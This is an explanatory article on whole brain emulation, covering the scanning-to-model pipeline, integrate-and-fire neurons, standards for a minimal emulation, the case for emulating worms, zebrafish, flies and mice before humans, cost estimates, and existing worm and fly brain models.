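# Emulating Animals Before Humans as a Test of Brain Emulation

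## What is a brain emulation, and why build animals first?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain. To make one, researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, work out from the scan how its neurons connect and how each one behaves, and run the result as software. The project is usually called "whole brain emulation", or informally "uploading". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly towards the goal.

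People pursue brain emulation for different reasons. Neuroscientists want a brain they can experiment on with full control, and clinicians want to test treatments quickly. Some people hope that an AI system with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align with human values. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that followed a workshop at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, adds the prospect of back-up copies of individual people. Most of these hopes concern human brains, but the plans begin with worms, fish larvae and flies and move up through mice, so that researchers can find out whether the method works before anyone applies it to a person.

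### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine can run another machine's programs by imitating its low-level operations. In their usage, a simulation matches a system's outward behavior, while an emulation also matches the internal causes of that behavior, at some chosen level of description.

They defined simulation and emulation in symbols. The brain's state at time t is x(t). Its next state depends on its inputs I and its present state through a rule f, so x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A readout g turns the state into an output, O(t) = g(x(t)). The model has its own state X, rule F and readout G. It simulates the brain if, starting in nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of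 the states. Matching outputs alone cannot show that the rules are the same, because a suitable G can make up for a wrong F.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model, a program that learns to predict text, trained on somebody's diary. Such a model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there is none. A diary holds far too little information to determine how the writer's brain works, so a model can fit every page and still have the wrong internal workings.

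Taken literally, the strict definition is too demanding. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until two nearly identical copies behave differently, and even three connected neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore adopted a looser standard. Brains work despite their own noise, so an emulation can have errors smaller than that noise and still behave within the range expected of the original. A fair test of an emulated fly would compare it with the range of things the real fly might have done, rather than require it to fire the same spikes at the same moments for an hour.

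### From a living animal to a running model

Researchers call the sequence of steps in brain emulation the pipeline. It begins while the source animal, the individual whose brain they will scan, is still alive. They record which of its neurons fire as it senses and moves. In calcium imaging, they engineer the neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium rushes into a firing cell, and film the glow through a microscope. Electrodes detect individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal, with much better timing but in fewer cells. Researchers can also use light to switch chosen neurons on or off and watch what changes elsewhere, which lets them identify causes and not just the correlations they get from recording alone.

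Some of these recordings help set the model's parameters. Others can serve as held-out tests, using data that the builder (the people or AI systems that turn the scan into a running emulation) has never seen. Coverage is still a problem. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and the closest attempt covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain.

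In the next step, which kills the animal, researchers perfuse the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, remove it and cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope images the sections one after another. At a spacing of 20 nanometres, an axon (a neuron's output fibre) one millimetre long runs through 50,000 images. These images show the shapes of cells well but contain little information about which signalling chemicals a cell releases or which receptors sit at a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. In expansion microscopy, a newer method, researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells, which makes synapses large enough to see with a light microscope. Fluorescent labels can mark particular proteins in the tissue.

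Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from image to image. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. AI models do most of the tracing, but they sometimes split one neuron into pieces or fuse two into one, and people then correct these errors by hand. By one estimate in the 2025 survey, it takes about 40 hours to correct the local branches of a single pyramidal neuron in mouse cortex, which is one of the hardest cells to trace. PATHFINDER, an AI proofreading system from Google, raised throughput 84-fold on high-quality images.

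A connectome is something like a circuit diagram with the component values missing. Someone building an emulation still has to decide how strongly each synapse acts, whether it excites or inhibits its target, and how quickly each neuron recovers after firing. The builder can adjust these values until the model neurons fire as the real ones did in recordings, but without recordings has to infer them from structure, which doesn't determine many of them. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), blamed this shortage of data for the lack of good models of even tiny animals. Limited computing power is a poor explanation in the case of a worm with some 300 neurons, since a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons.

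To run the model, a computer calculates every neuron's new state at each small time step from its old state and the signals that reach it. To produce behaviour, the model also needs embodiment, which is a connection to a simulated or robotic body. Software converts light or touch in the virtual world into activity in the sensory neurons, and activity in the motor neurons into movement. Researchers can then compare the movement with the animal's. A mismatch may come from a wiring error, badly set parameters or too crude a model of the neuron, and it means researchers have something left to measure.

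### The integrate-and-fire neuron

Very large brain models often represent each neuron in little detail. A common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose only changing quantity is the voltage across the cell's membrane.

The derivation in *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a section of the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, starts from two facts about that membrane. It insulates well, so charge that flows into the cell builds up and raises the voltage, as in a capacitor. It also leaks, so the charge gradually escapes, as through a resistor. Together these give

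τ · du/dt = −(u − u₀) + R · I(t)

where u is the voltage, u₀ its resting value, I(t) the incoming current and R the resistance of the leak. The time constant τ is the resistance times the capacitance, and for a typical neuron it is around ten milliseconds. In words: input pushes the voltage up, the leak pulls it back towards rest, and the pull grows with the distance from rest. A separate rule handles firing. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and the voltage drops at once to a reset value below the threshold. The model ignores the shape of the spike and keeps only its time.

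When a steady current I₀ starts to flow into a resting neuron, the voltage climbs towards a ceiling of u₀ + R · I₀, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the ceiling is below the threshold, the neuron never fires, however long the current lasts. If it is above, the neuron fires and its voltage resets and climbs again, in a regular rhythm. Two weak pulses two milliseconds apart add up, but the same pulses fifty milliseconds apart hardly do, because the charge from the first has leaked away by the time the second arrives.

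In a network, the current I(t) comes from other neurons. The connectome determines which neurons contribute, and the sign and strength of each synapse determine whether a spike raises or lowers the next cell's voltage and by how much.

Point neuron models treat the cell as if it had no size. They are attractive because they need little computation, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per neuron per millisecond. However, they leave out the ion channels in the membrane and the branching shape of the cell, so they lose behaviour such as firing in bursts. Multi-compartment models divide the cell into sections, each with its own voltage, and need far more computation.

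### What counts as a minimal emulation

Researchers have set different standards for how much a model can leave out and still count as an emulation rather than a simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues proposed a "minimal brain emulation" and listed its requirements on the website of the survey *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. Schons, who led the survey, set a much higher standard for a "biologically faithful" emulation in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), written for newcomers.

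| | Minimal brain emulation | Biologically faithful emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Approximately all | All |
| Wiring | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses | Verified wiring diagram |
| Cell types | Diverse | Diverse, including non-neural cells |
| Neuron model | Point neurons or better | Detailed multi-compartment neurons |
| Timing | Timescale of spiking | Milliseconds |
| Change in connections | Not listed | Full growth and pruning |
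| Neuromodulators | Not listed | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Body | Not listed | Virtual body |

(Neuromodulators are signalling chemicals, such as dopamine, that change how neurons respond.) Even the definition of "approximately all" varies. The survey sets the threshold for a whole brain at 90% of neurons, while its website sets it at 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. More importantly, a model with no capacity to learn could meet every item on the minimal list.

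Zanichelli and colleagues caution that a model that meets their five requirements is only a candidate emulation and may not be accurate. Its fidelity, meaning how closely its predictions match a biological reference, has to be measured separately. A fly model could meet all five requirements and still walk unlike any real fly. The requirements cover what goes into the model, and checking whether those components are right requires comparing the model with a real fly.

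### Why start with animals

Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work toward human emulation into two phases. In the first, researchers develop scanning and modelling on partial systems and find out how much detail an emulation needs. The second begins once an automated pipeline can take in a tissue sample and produce a model of it. Researchers would then emulate whole animals, starting with a worm with a fixed nervous system, then a snail or insect that can learn, a mouse or rat, a larger mammal, and finally a human. If they train the insect before scanning it, they can check whether its emulation still shows the trained response. Emulating a rodent would show that the approach can handle mammalian anatomy, and emulating a larger mammal would give better evidence about memory and individuality.

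One reason for this order was that smaller brains take less computing power to emulate. Sandberg and Bostrom expected computers that could emulate simple mammals to arrive one to two decades before computers that could emulate humans.

The 2025 survey proposes a similar order because of a different bottleneck, which is data. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely hard for the foreseeable future, whereas scans of dead mammalian tissue can keep growing. So they want researchers to collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish larvae and flies, and use the data to learn how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour. Researchers could check the predictions in these animals, where they can measure everything, and then apply the method to brains where they mostly have the scan. Schons likewise thinks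 the field must master brains of under a million neurons before it moves on to human brains.

Researchers repeatedly give three reasons for emulating animals before humans: mistakes are less serious, they can compare the emulation with a living animal, and they can use small brains to learn which biological details matter.

One reason to start with small animals is financial. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that validated emulations of small animals would guide, and help justify, the much larger spending that mammals require. Another reason is the possible harm to the emulation itself. Sandberg and Bostrom left open whether an emulation would have experiences, and they placed the investigation of safety concerns at the large-mammal stage, before any human emulation. If emulations do have experiences, a botched human emulation might be a damaged person. A botched worm emulation would be less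 worrying, though it would be hard to dismiss concern for an emulated mouse.

Comparison with a living animal is the most useful of the three for testing, because it allows experiments that nobody could do on a healthy person. Researchers can silence a chosen set of neurons in a fly, silence the same set in the emulation, and see whether both stumble in the same way. Human recordings at this level of detail come only from clinical settings and cover tiny volumes of tissue. However, scanning destroys the source animal's brain, so any later comparison must rely on recordings from before its death or on other members of its species. Schons also expects builders to pool data from many animals, which would make the first emulations generic, with no individual animal whose behavior they should match.

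Brain emulation depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that the details below some level can be replaced by a summary. Computers have such a level. One can predict what a program will do without tracking the currents in each transistor, because the logic does not depend on their finer variations. An informal poll at the 2007 workshop put the cut-off for brains somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside cells, which is a wide range and was only a guess. If there is no usable cut-off, emulation fails. Researchers can look for one by emulating the same small brain at several levels of detail and checking which versions match the animal, and a worm's brain is small enough to make repeating this practical.

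### If AI systems do the building

Sandberg and Bostrom argued that people could emulate a brain without fully understanding it. They held that a builder needs an inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change, and that the behaviour would emerge from these whether or not the experimenters understood it. People could still check individual steps, for instance by comparing a traced neuron with the images or questioning a parameter.

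AI builders would take away most of that. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the entire pipeline, since chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be processed. This suggests that AI systems will take over the computational half first: tracing, proofreading, setting parameters and writing the model. Errors are also easiest to overlook in those steps. At 40 hours a neuron, proofreading the roughly 70 million neurons of a mouse would take about 1.4 million working years. Most neurons would take less time, but even a tenth of that total is impractical. Systems like PATHFINDER save time because people check less of the work.

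People would therefore have to judge the emulation by tests, and animals would give them a way to check whether the tests were any good. Suppose an AI-built fly emulation passes its validation suite, the fixed set of tests it must pass before the next stage begins. Researchers can then run an experiment on living flies that nobody had planned when the emulation was built, and see whether the emulation predicts the result. If the prediction is wrong, the suite was too easy. With a human emulation, many of the experiments that could expose a weak suite would be off limits.

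Some checks do not need an animal. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed "phantom datasets", in which a program grows artificial neural tissue whose wiring is known exactly. Researchers cut the tissue into virtual slices, run the reconstruction software on them and count the connections it gets wrong. They can score the result without understanding how the software reached it. The method does not test whether the finished model behaves like an animal, and software trained on the same artificial tissue could score well but still do badly on a real brain.

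## Which animals should come first, and in what order?

The choice of species determines which tests of an emulation are possible. Researchers want an animal whose brain they can map, record from and interfere with, and whose behaviour they already know well. No single species meets all these criteria best, so people who agree on starting with animals still propose different orders of species.

### What makes a species suitable

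Size is the obvious criterion, since a smaller brain takes less work to scan and less computing power to run. But comparisons by neuron count and by volume can give quite different results. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, but Zanichelli and colleagues put its brain at 10,000 times the volume. The work of scanning depends mostly on volume, while the computing power needed depends on the number of neurons and synapses.

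A species with a finished connectome saves a project years of work. Researchers also need to record the living brain, and a transparent brain can matter more for this than a small one. An adult fly's brain has about half the volume of a larval zebrafish's, but it is much harder to film because the air-filled tubes that carry oxygen into it (tracheae) scatter and distort light. Researchers also need genetic tools to get the genes for glowing proteins and light-sensitive switches into the right neurons. In flies, they can often restrict such a gene to a single type of cell, which they can't yet do as precisely in other laboratory species.

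Researchers have more ways to detect a faulty emulation if the animal has many well-studied behaviours. If the animal can learn, they can also check whether the emulation has the animal's memories. Similarity to humans is another advantage, but people find it hardest to justify harming the animals whose brains most resemble ours.

### The five usual species

Most plans choose from the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly and the mouse, and end with the human. The figures below come mainly from Zanichelli and colleagues, with the zebrafish and fly entries updated to late 2026. The costs are order-of-magnitude estimates for a whole project, including data collection and modelling.

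| | Neurons | Brain volume | Most neurons recorded at once | Connectome | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | About 50% | About ten, from different individuals | $10 million or more |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 to 140,000 | 0.08 mm³ | 50 to 80%, depending on the neuron count | Draft of a whole brain, proofreading unfinished | Low hundreds of millions |
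| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | Tens of thousands | Complete for a female brain and for a male brain and nerve cord | Low hundreds of millions |
| Mouse | 70 million | 420 to 460 mm³ | About 1% | 1 mm³ of cortex (0.2% of the brain) | $1 billion or more |
| Human | 86 billion | About 1.2 million mm³ | Hundreds of cells | 1 mm³ of cortex (0.00007% of the brain) | $10 billion or more |

The zebrafish entries changed most in 2026. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, a joint project with Harvard and Google, has produced a draft connectome of a six-day-old larva. The team recorded the larva's brain activity before scanning its brain. Proofreading is still under way and will take about 35 person-years in total. Other laboratories can request access to the draft if they agree not to submit papers using it before December 2027.

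This draft map contains about 140,000 neurons, which casts doubt on an older figure. Zanichelli and colleagues assumed that a larva has about 100,000, so recording 70,000 to 80,000 of them looked like near-complete coverage. The team recorded roughly 70,000 in this fish, about half the new count. *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain* (Chen, 2026) accordingly describes matching activity to wiring for "a majority" of the neurons, which is still far more than anyone has managed in another vertebrate. Harvard University has released a second zebrafish map, of a seven-day-old larva, for outside researchers to help proofread. Its 187,053 cell bodies include those in the spinal cord and ganglia as well as the brain.

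The fly is ahead on wiring. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of the male's brain and nerve cord in September 2026. An early version was already available when the 2025 survey came out. The cord, roughly the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, adds about 33,000 neurons to those in the brain. Connecting a fly model to a simulated body requires the cord, because the brain's commands to the legs and wings pass through it.

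Researchers have recorded and mapped very little of the human brain. They have inserted fine probes during surgery and recorded up to about 100 neurons at once, typically for 10 to 20 minutes. The mapped cubic millimetre came from a patient having surgery for epilepsy. Software found about 16,000 neurons in it, and the original release included 104 that people had fully proofread.

### What a mouse connectome would cost

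In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain. According to Schons, it expected 20 electron microscopes to run for about five years, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million. Human proofreading would add $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. Schons now thinks a first map could cost between $100 million and the low hundreds of millions, and later maps could cost tens of millions.

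Proofreading accounts for nearly all of the difference. If software such as PATHFINDER cut that work 80-fold, Wellcome's proofreading bill would fall to roughly $90 million to $260 million. Adding Wellcome's imaging costs gives a total of about $300 million to $560 million. Getting down to $100 million would also require cheaper imaging, which Schons hopes light microscopes and expanded tissue will provide. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, is trying to make tracing easier by giving each neuron its own combination of coloured protein tags, so that software can recognise pieces of the same cell even across a gap in the images.

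Nobody has used any of these methods on a whole mouse brain. The MICrONS consortium densely reconstructed the largest piece so far, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025 people had proofread just over 1,700 of its axons. Current projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain, which will be a much better test of whether the lower estimates are realistic.

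The human estimate is less certain. Schons multiplies the mouse figure by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for a first human connectome at current equipment prices. Yet he expects the first human emulation, which would need far more than a connectome, to cost tens of billions by the late 2040s. Both figures can be right only if prices fall much further or if the emulation requires less than a full map. He allows for costs ten times higher and a delay of 20 to 50 years.

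### What each animal adds

Researchers have the best chance of measuring a complete nervous system in the worm. They can identify almost every neuron in a living animal by colour labels, and they have measured how activating one neuron affects another for 23,433 pairs. Worms are alike enough that researchers can combine data from many of them, and an ordinary computer can run the model. If an emulation of the worm's 300 neurons fails even with complete data, researchers can rule out missing data as the cause and look for what else the model lacks.

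But the worm is an unusual test case. Many of its neurons signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, so a method that works on them may not work on neurons that spike. The worm can learn to associate a smell with food or harm, but its behaviour is limited and it has little individuality. It is also surprisingly hard to film. Schons notes that a crawling worm's head swings sideways by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software loses track of.

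Larval zebrafish have spiking neurons and a brain built on the vertebrate plan. They are transparent, and until about day 15 they breathe through their skin, so researchers can hold one still in a gel under the microscope without paralysing or anaesthetising it. Calcium imaging has covered most of the brain at about one picture a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes. Newer voltage imaging takes more than 200 pictures a second, but so far it has covered only a quarter to a third of the brain, in one fish.

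A Harvard poster, *Recurrent Networks Across Inter- and Intra- Regions*, describes long-range loops in the mapped larva between the pallium, in the forebrain, and a relay area below it. Because the larva is a vertebrate, these may correspond to the loops between thalamus and cortex in mammals. If they do, researchers could study a simple version of a mammalian circuit in an animal where they can record both ends of it.

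The drawback is that the fish are so young. At five or six days old, when most whole-brain recordings take place, a larva can get used to a repeated stimulus and learn to avoid a place where it received shocks, but its memory and individuality are limited. Pigment begins to block the view of the brain after a week or two. The brain also changes within hours, so two larvae a day apart in age may differ because they are different individuals or just because one is older.

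An adult fly avoids that problem because it has finished developing, and researchers have imaged the same fly repeatedly over as many as 50 days. It also does much more that researchers can compare with an emulation. Automated video analysis has distinguished over 100 behavioural states. Flies court with species-specific songs, remember the outcomes of fights, and differ from one another in stable ways, such as preferring to turn left or right.

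The fly's genetic tools make it the best of the five for perturbation tests, in which researchers silence or activate the same neurons in the animal and the emulation. Its connectome also makes it more practical to search systematically for which neurons influence which. The fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, but only about 0.01% of those pairs are in direct contact. If neurons without a direct connection have little direct effect on each other, researchers would need to measure only about 2 million pairs. That assumption may not hold where signalling chemicals spread beyond synapses.

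Recordings of brain activity are worse in the fly than in the fish. Researchers who surgically removed the fly's tracheae have imaged its whole brain 28 times a second, but each measurement blurred together 10 micrometres of depth, and the cell bodies are only 2 to 6 micrometres across. The fly's wiring diagram is excellent, but its activity data are patchy and usually come from other individuals. Until 2026, the fish had good activity data but no comparable wiring diagram. Now that both exist for one larva, the fish looks like the better animal for learning how wiring predicts activity, and the fly for testing whether a model behaves properly.

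The mouse adds a mammalian cortex, with regions that correspond to ones in the human brain. Only about 8.6 million of its 70 million neurons are in the neocortex, while about 52 million are in the cerebellum, so much of the work of emulating a mouse would go into regions outside the neocortex. Mice have complex social lives and navigate well, though their eyesight is poor and they rely on it far less than humans do. A bigger difference from the smaller animals is that researchers can't record most of the mouse's brain, because light scatters too much for them to see individual cells more than about 1 to 1.5 millimetres down. The mouse is therefore the first of the five animals whose emulation would have to rely mostly on inference from structure, as a human's would.

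### Are the jumps too large?

The number of neurons rises about 500-fold from worm to fly, another 500-fold from fly to mouse, and about 1,200-fold from mouse to human. Smaller steps are available. Collins, in *Model Organisms for Whole-Brain Emulation*, an overview for the Carboncopies Foundation, suggests *Megaphragma viggianii*, a parasitic wasp about 0.2 millimetres long with about 8,600 brain cells. That number falls between the worm's and the fly's, although most of the wasp's neurons have, unusually, lost their nuclei. A fly larva, with about 10,000 neurons and a complete connectome, would also be an intermediate step, and has much better genetic tools.

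Collins makes a case for bees as a step between fly and mouse. A honeybee has about a million neurons, seven times as many as a fly. Honeybees can do simple addition and subtraction, and bumblebees have learned to solve puzzles by watching trained companions, so an emulated bee would face much harder tests of learning than an emulated fly. Electron microscopes could already image a brain that size, but bee researchers have few genetic tools, and a bee would bring the project no closer to a vertebrate brain.

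*Danionella*, a genus of tiny fish that stay transparent as adults, would be a natural successor to the zebrafish larva. Researchers could study the same mature vertebrate repeatedly without the rapid development that complicates such work in larvae. Zanichelli and colleagues name it among the species they had no room to cover. An adult zebrafish has around 10 million neurons, which would bring it closer to the mouse in brain size, but it lacks the transparency that made the larva attractive.

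The smallest mammalian candidate is the Etruscan shrew. Its brain measures about 80 cubic millimetres, roughly a sixth of a mouse's, and its cortex is thin enough for a microscope to image its full depth in a living animal. Collins sees the shrew as a rehearsal for the mouse. Its smaller brain would have saved a lot of money at 2023 prices. The case for it is weaker if a mouse connectome costs a few hundred million dollars, because shrew researchers would have to do without many of the strains, tools and behavioural data available for mice. A shrew's brain is also still about 2,000 times the volume of a fly's, so most of the jump from fly to mammal would remain.

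Neuron counts also don't show why this jump is difficult. Schons puts the limit for comprehensive recording at about a cubic millimetre of brain. Researchers can hope to check a model's neurons against the real ones in brains below that size, but in larger brains they have to trust predictions from structure for most of the brain. A bee would add neurons without necessarily exceeding the limit, while a shrew would exceed it almost as far as a mouse does.

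A piece of mouse brain may be a better intermediate stage than another species. The MICrONS cubic millimetre has about as many neurons as a fly's brain but ten times as many synapses. Before scanning it, the consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex over 14 sessions totalling nearly 20 hours. Researchers can try to predict those recordings from the wiring. This would test, in mammalian tissue, the inference from wiring to activity that a mouse emulation would depend on. It can't show that a whole emulated mouse would behave correctly, because a piece of cortex has no behaviour and gets much of its input from outside. Researchers could also rehearse with a fish by giving the emulation's builder the full scan but activity from only 1% of the neurons, and keeping the other recordings for testing.

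An extra animal is easier to justify between mouse and human. Rats would add little, as their brains are only about four times the volume of a mouse's. Collins thinks their main value would be in psychiatric research, and warns that experiments on a possibly sentient emulated rat would need their own ethical scrutiny. Adding a marmoset and a macaque would divide the jump into fairly even steps. A marmoset's brain, at about 8,000 cubic millimetres, is about 18 times the volume of a mouse's, a macaque's is about 12 times the volume of a marmoset's, and a human's is about 12 times the volume of a macaque's.

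Collins prefers the marmoset if there is to be only one. Marmosets are small, live in family groups and communicate a great deal by voice, and researchers already have some genetic tools for them. Macaques are closer relatives of humans and have more similar visual and motor systems, but they are large, sometimes aggressive and expensive to house. Images of a macaque's brain would take up about 208 exabytes before compression, against 11.6 for a marmoset's and about one for a mouse's. (An exabyte is a million terabytes.)

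Emulating a primate would also show whether a method that works in mice depends on something particular to mice. Zanichelli and colleagues cite one comparison in which macaque neurons received two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than mouse neurons. A builder who tuned a method only on rodents might not notice that it relied on their denser wiring. It would be better to find that out in a marmoset than in a person. But the marmoset stage would be slow and expensive, since scaling Schons's mouse estimate by volume suggests a few billion dollars for the first connectome alone. A marmoset also has a stronger moral claim than any animal before it in the sequence.

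### Four proposed orders

Zanichelli and colleagues don't rank the worm, larval zebrafish and fly among themselves, and they want work on mammalian scanning to go ahead at the same time. Schons expects the first success to come "most likely in zebrafish", and estimates three to eight years for a good emulation of an animal with under a million neurons. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, repeated that range for both fish and fly in May 2026. One of its researchers, Anton Arkhipov, co-wrote the survey, so this isn't independent support.

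Ed Boyden, a neuroscientist who helped develop expansion microscopy and the use of light to control neurons, has argued with colleagues for starting with the worm. Their essay in The Transmitter, *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, then moves to the zebrafish, the mouse and perhaps the human, skipping the fly. Their preferred method explains this choice fairly well. They want to stimulate neurons one by one or in groups, record the response throughout the nervous system, and build the model from the measured effects. As they point out, nobody can divide a living brain into parts and image them separately. The method therefore suits transparent animals much better than flies. A related proposal that Collins describes would use tens of thousands of worms. Without the fly, the first adult animal with a rich social life in the sequence is the mouse, whose whole brain researchers cannot record.

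Collins gives the longest list, running from the worm through the wasp, fly, bees, zebrafish and shrew to the mouse, rat, marmoset and macaque, and says that progress need not follow it strictly. The list is useful as a set of options, particularly because it includes the marmoset. Working through all of it would be wasteful, because each new species needs its own genetic tools and recording methods, and several of the animals would test much the same thing as those next to them on the list.

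The startup Eon Systems plans the shortest route to human emulation. The Decoder reported that it began with the fly and planned to emulate a mouse within two years, and Futurism reported that it hopes eventually to reach "human-scale emulation". The company's own post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly a work in progress. By March 2028, two years after that post, a large American programme to map the mouse brain aims to have scanned about a thirtieth of it. The programme aims to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Unless Eon produces a mouse connectome itself, much faster than anyone else expects to, it will have to guess most of the wiring. It would also be skipping the zebrafish, the one vertebrate in which it could check its guesses about the activity of a large share of the neurons.

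## Has any animal been emulated yet?

Nobody has yet emulated an animal. Zanichelli and colleagues scored published brain models from 0 to 3 on each of ten dimensions. No model scored highly on all ten, and some dimensions were missing from every model. Researchers have working models of worms and flies, and of parts of fish and mouse brains. These models combine measurements from animals, guesses, and values found by training, in proportions that vary widely.

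### The worm

The worm's wiring has been public since 1986, but the wiring alone was not enough to reproduce its behavior. In 2004, a group in Hiroshima began work on a virtual worm that pulled back when prodded. Nobody knew how strong the real synapses were, so the group used machine learning to find strengths that produced this response. The virtual worm's recoil is therefore weak evidence of how a real worm pulls back.

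OpenWorm is an open collaboration that started in 2011. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014), in *OpenWorm*, described its aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. The long-term goal was to model all 959 cells of the body, beginning with the 302 neurons and 95 muscle cells needed for crawling. In 2015 the project's coordinator, Stephen Larson, estimated that it was "only 20 to 30 percent" of the way to its goal. According to a later overview, also called *OpenWorm*, by 2018 the project had connected c302, a framework for modelling the nervous system, to a model of the soft body moving through fluid or gel. But the modellers still had to guess the strength of most synapses, and whether many of them excite or inhibit.

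According to a 2026 review, *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, these combined models also remained largely open-loop. The network could drive the muscles, but it received no sensory feedback from the body's surroundings. A worm model of this kind can crawl but can't follow a smell to its source.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, connects a model brain to a simulated body whose movements change what the worm senses next. The simulated worm senses an attractive substance and moves towards it in a zigzag, much as real worms do. The brain model has 136 neurons, including 15 sensory and 80 motor neurons. Each neuron has a realistic shape, divided into compartments, and 14 families of ion channels. The neurons are joined by 1,115 chemical synapses and 786 gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between cells. The cell shapes and wiring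 come from real worms, but Zhao and colleagues tuned the strengths of the connections until the simulated neurons' activity rose and fell together roughly as it does in recordings of real neurons.

BAAIWorm has the most detailed neurons of the whole-animal models discussed here, but it leaves out more than half of the worm's nervous system. *Mechanistic bridges* therefore treats it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not as a digital twin. Newer work has mostly built around such models. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) combines wiring, neural activity and body mechanics to identify the pathways behind particular behaviours. *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (2026) uses BAAIWorm's brain to control a robot. The worm network stays fixed, and training changes only the software that turns camera images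 into the network's inputs and its motor neurons' voltages into the robot's movements. This may be useful for robotics, but it doesn't test whether the model matches a worm.

### A whole fly brain with identical neurons

By contrast, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled nearly every neuron in the adult fly's brain, 127,400 in total, but gave each one almost no detail.

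Every neuron in the model is the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit. It rests at −52 millivolts, fires at −45, and stays silent unless stimulated. A connection's strength is its number of synapses times a fixed 0.275 millivolts, and is negative if the sending neuron is inhibitory. Each spike adds this amount to the level towards which the receiving neuron's voltage is moving, and the addition fades over a few milliseconds. The voltage responds too slowly to get near that level. The model's equations show that a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so most neurons fire only when several inputs arrive close together.

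The wiring came from FlyWire, a connectome of one female fly's brain, and the voltages and time constants came from earlier experiments and models. Software predicted each neuron's transmitter from the appearance of its synapses, and the team assumed that glutamate, which can excite or inhibit in flies, always inhibits. They didn't train the model, and the only number they set by hand was the 0.275 millivolts. They chose it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second would make MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube), fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

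Because of that calibration, MN9's response to sugar isn't an independent success. But the constant applies to every connection in the brain, so it can't explain which other neurons respond. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation that used the correct strengths.

The largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region. Shiu and colleagues used light to activate each type in living flies and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model predicted that activating 11 of the types would lift it, and 10 did. It predicted no effect for the other 95, but 4 of those also lifted it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, only 9 more than if it had predicted "no effect" every time.

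A more impressive result concerned Ir94e neurons, a little-understood group of taste neurons. Earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that they would suppress feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to very sweet food. Experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions.

The model also made accurate predictions about grooming, which was not used to set the constant. Flies clean their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons there fire. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to aBN1, a cell that helps trigger the cleaning, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate aBN1, and recordings from flies matched this prediction. The synapse counts alone would have suggested that both groups activate it. In the model, the second group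 has a weaker effect because it also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1, but nobody had yet tested this explanation in a fly.

Experiments agreed with 91% of the 164 predictions the team could test, or 84% if the 106-type screen is excluded. Raising or lowering the constant by 30% reduced the overall figure only to 88% or 85%. The assumption about glutamate mattered more. When the team made glutamate excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. Several of the clearest failures involved inhibitory neurons or neurons that release neuromodulators.

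The model comes close to the minimal standard that Zanichelli and colleagues proposed, which isn't surprising, since Shiu co-wrote their survey. It has real wiring and spiking point neurons, and it includes about 91% of the 139,255 neurons in FlyWire, just above the survey's threshold. But the standard also requires diverse cell types, and the model has only excitatory and inhibitory ones. The tests also covered little of what a fly does. Each simulation lasted one second, and the predictions were about taste and antennal grooming.

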